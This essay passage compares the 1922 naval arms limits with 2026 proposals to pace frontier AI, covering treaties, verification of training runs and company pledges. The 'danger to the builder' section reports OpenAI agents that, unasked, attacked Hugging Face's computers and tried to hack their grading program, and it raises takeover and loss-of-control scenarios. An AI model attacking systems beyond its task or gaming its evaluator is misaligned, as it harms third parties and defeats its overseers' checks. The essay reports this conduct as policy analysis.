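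These writers have interests, as the admirals did. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and shares are easier to sell in a company that expects to shape world history than in one that makes useful software. That is a good reason to discount what company heads say about AI's power, but it matters less in explaining why governments refuse limits, because the governments seem to believe these claims.

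### The doubters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy enormously but over decades, because firms had to reorganise before they could use them well. If they are right, a better model in a laboratory adds to national power only as fast as hospitals, offices and armies learn to use it, and a lead of a few months is worth fairly little.

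Researchers disagree widely about when AI will outperform people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests that neither answer should be relied on heavily. AI has also improved a great deal since then, and the respondents might well give earlier dates now.

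Doubts about AI give governments less reason to agree to limits than doubts about the battleship did. A sceptic in the British Cabinet could save taxpayers tens of millions of pounds by agreeing to a limit. Private investors pay for most AI development, so a finance minister saves very little when a company stops training a model, and may lose tax revenue and growth. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology therefore has no strong reason to sign a treaty limiting it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this view, oppose drastic limits, such as rules to keep powerful models in a few hands, because they think these would concentrate power and do harm if AI turned out to be ordinary. They would rather help institutions withstand accidents and misuse.

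### What a limit costs the leader

For people who do think AI is decisive, the threshold calculation favors continuing to develop it. A limit would save little and could lead to the loss of national independence, so even a slight chance that AI will settle the contest is enough to justify going on. The leading country would give up the most by accepting a limit.

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines this problem using a fairly mild hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would promise to declare in advance any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a certain size. If both countries expect any lead to be temporary, both gain from having fewer surprises. If a large lead could become permanent, the country behind may still welcome the warning, but the leader would be giving away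 part of its advantage. Daley does not claim to know which of these cases is true.

Trump's conduct fits the second. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he had asked American companies not to slow down, so that they would keep their dominance over China. Harding also had a lead, but he gave it up for two reasons that don't apply to Trump. His voters wanted lower taxes, and Congress had only partly paid for his ships.

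Even the proposals for slowing down protect the American lead. Amodei wants to slow the pace without losing what he calls "the United States’ lead in AI", and he has backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Alberto reports that Beijing called this a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to keep China down and preserve an American monopoly. This hostility is easy to understand, because Japan at least got a freeze on American bases in return for its lower ratio in 1922, while nobody has publicly offered China anything of similar value for staying second.

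Breakout is also quicker with AI than it was with ships. The *Yamato* took about four years to build, and the United States used the time to build battleships of its own. A company can train a model in months and copy it in minutes. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after someone has finished and copied the model, their report comes too late to serve as a warning. The more decisive a government thinks AI is, the more harm it will expect from learning of a breach late, and the more intrusive the inspections it will demand before signing.

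AI capability is also harder to count than battleships. A government in 1921 could count its rivals' capital ships fairly easily, because a hull of 30,000 or 40,000 tons sat in a shipyard for years. AI capability is not visible in this way, so most proposals focus on the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the training runs they carry out. Under Daley's agreement, data centres would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and the chips might produce proof of the work they had done without revealing the training method. He thinks a large training run is visible enough to serve as a measure for now. It will not always be a good measure, because better methods get more capability out of the same chips, and some newer models improve by spending more computing time on each answer, without new training. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the political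 scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses for the other side to exploit. Someone inspecting a data centre might learn how a laboratory organises its most valuable work, or which sites serve the army, whereas a count of battleships revealed little that was secret.

### A danger to the builder

Some of the people who build frontier AI fear that their own systems might turn on them. Naval officers had no such fear of battleships, although they knew that their ships could kill their own crews, as three battle cruisers had at Jutland. When Britain wanted to ban submarines, it was afraid of those belonging to other countries.

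Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for this fear. The first is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand the results. The second is an incident earlier in the year, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, unasked, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading their performance. The damage was small, but he thought that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is solid evidence that agents can go far beyond their instructions, but the date and scale of the predicted disaster are his own estimates.

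Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology through bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two would be useful. Lloyd George also wanted time to see how technology developed, but he could wait without building anything. Amodei needs capable models to learn from, which is partly why he wants to slow development and not stop it.

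A rough example with invented numbers shows how fear of losing control of AI could affect a country's willingness to accept a limit. Suppose a leading country values being first to decisive AI at 100 units and thinks it has a 70 per cent chance if both countries race. An equal limit lowers that chance to 50 per cent, an expected loss of 20 units. If the country counts losing control as a loss of 500 units, the limit is worth accepting when it cuts that risk by more than four percentage points. If the country slows down alone, its chance of being first falls further, say to 40 per cent, and the risk hardly changes because its rival carries on.

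| The leader's situation | What it gives up | Cut in the risk of losing control | Value of that cut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limit, large risk | 20 | 6 points | 30 | Accept |
| Slowing alone, same risk | 30 | 2 points | 10 | Refuse |
| Shared limit, small risk | 20 | 1 point | 5 | Refuse |
| Shared limit, prize doubled, same risk | 40 | 6 points | 30 | Refuse |
| Shared limit, prize and risk both doubled | 40 | 12 points | 60 | Accept |

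An equal limit raises the trailing country's chance of being first from 30 to 50 per cent, so that country would accept it even without fearing a loss of control. The leader would accept only if it had that fear. Growing capability does not by itself make agreement more likely, because it raises the value of being first as well as the danger, and a leader that notices only the value becomes less willing to sign.

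In the United States, Amodei and Trump both think AI will decide a great deal, but they differ about the danger. VOA reported that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and said it had some bad elements that needed watching. The same report quotes an essay by Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they were. The battleship's doubters wanted limits because they thought the ship might be worth little, while those asking for limits on AI include some of the people who rate its power highest.

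### Statements, pauses and limits in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They wanted these tools because, they said, each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow alone, which is the problem in the second row of the table.

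In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

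The company leaders had not all endorsed the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, thought research itself was unlikely to slow but that firms could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that does this still has the capabilities, just as a navy still has a battleship it keeps in harbour. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition among them had driven much of their progress.

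On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to supervise all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and sets up no common auditor or testing method. The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, in a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The four promises do not limit how capable a model may become or how soon a company may train the next one.

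At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Mint. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people must always take part in military decisions, though neither government put this in a written statement. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

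On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. According to UA.News, he said that no accident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety work and was moving more than a hundred other employees. It continued smaller research runs, which Amodei admitted would recover part of the lost time.

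Britain's halt to battleship building in 1919 is a fair comparison, since Britain also stopped alone while its rivals continued. But Britain saved money by stopping, whereas Anthropic had just taken billions from investors who expected it to grow, and it delayed the product they were funding. This makes the pause better evidence of real fear than any number of essays. However, the pause was short, and a company can stop for six weeks without losing its competitive position.

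On the same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for an American law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. One suggestion was that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, with companies proving their safeguards before each new level.

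David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could bear the fixed costs of compliance and small ones could not. His objection has some force against audits and paperwork, but less against speed limits on the largest models, which small companies do not build.

The blogger Zvi attacks from the other side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants much stricter rules and doubts that risk reports or audits would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He also says embedded evaluators have received less access than companies promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. If a company keeps secrets from evaluators it invited, a government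 will probably keep far more from a rival's inspectors.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter | Statement | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay, with promises from Anthropic and OpenAI to admit evaluators | Statement and voluntary promise | Secrecy, in part |
| Late September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement to talk | Nothing |
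| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary promise | How companies check their models |
| November | Understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions | Unwritten agreement | Military use, in principle |
| November to January | Anthropic's delay in pre-training | Unilateral pause | One company's next model |
| 30 November | Amodei's principles for a law and OpenAI's proposed ceiling | Proposals | Nothing yet |

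At the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan. The closest thing to a binding limit on the growth of frontier AI is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China. The United States imposed it unilaterally to stay ahead, and has since licensed some sales.

Eleven weeks is a short time compared with the fourteen months between Senator Borah's first call for a naval agreement and the treaty of 1922. Little that looked like a limit happened in the first half of that period, but Harding's government wanted a treaty and had started to sound out the other powers within seven months of Borah's call. In 2026, by contrast, the president was refusing the limits that the companies were asking for. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause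 advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep people in control of AI. Neither could commit the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

### The naval treaties in writing about AI

Writers on AI have cited the naval limits mostly as a warning. *AI Dialogue with China*, an article from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, welcomes talks between the American and Chinese governments but opposes signing anything. It argues that the other navies had spent years reorganising around the Washington limits before Japan abandoned them, so the treaty rewarded the country willing to leave it. It adds that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", so cheating would be harder to detect.

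The point about tonnage is a good one, but the history is weaker. Japan gave two years' notice, so it stayed bound until the end of 1936 and the other navies had time to respond. The institute also blames the treaty's failure on the difficulty of checking compliance, but that cannot explain why a country left openly. The Soviet Union is a better example for its case. After signing the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, it secretly built a huge programme to make them, in laboratories that looked much like lawful ones. A forbidden training run might be as hard to tell from a permitted one.

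Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, claim that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty and with Soviet conduct in the Cold War. These precedents are real, but they cannot show what China intends, and the events of autumn 2026 fit the claim badly. If China hoped to trap its rival in a treaty, it might have shown some interest when the heads of American companies proposed slowing down. Instead, Beijing denounced Amodei's plan, though that plan included chip controls, and Beijing might have reacted differently to one without them.

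Supporters of an AI treaty also use the analogy, and in online discussions of an AI pause they have cited the Washington Naval Treaty as a negotiated halt to a strategically important weapon that the parties did not immediately break. Others reply that the United States went on to build ten battleships and well over a hundred aircraft carriers, so the pause led to more ships than ever. But most of those carriers were built for the Second World War and would probably have been built without the treaty. A stronger objection is that a limit moves competition to whatever it leaves out, as happened with cruisers in the 1920s. A ceiling on training runs would leave companies free to use more computing power on each answer.

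Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, draws on several past arms agreements to propose a much stricter treaty. It would create an international body to monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. He admits that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI. The delegates at Washington had a different aim. Britain and the United States each feared the other's fleet, so Hughes could satisfy both with any total, as long as the two were equal. Equal limits don't help someone who fears the technology itself, since two countries with equally uncontrollable systems are both in danger. Such a person needs a ceiling on what anyone builds, as Scher and OpenAI's founders propose in very different forms, so the 5:5:3 ratio is of little use as a model.

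Daley is the most careful about how far old treaties can help. He borrows methods from them, such as joint technical tests before governments settle their positions, but not their politics. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the science, and the governments ended up with a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting. Daley expects similar quarrels over how large a hidden training run a treaty must be able to detect, with opponents presenting every conceivable evasion as proof that verification is impossible. Some nuclear agreements also rested on each side accepting parity and knowing that the other could destroy it. He doubts that AI offers the same basis, since a government that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has accepted neither parity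 nor its own vulnerability.
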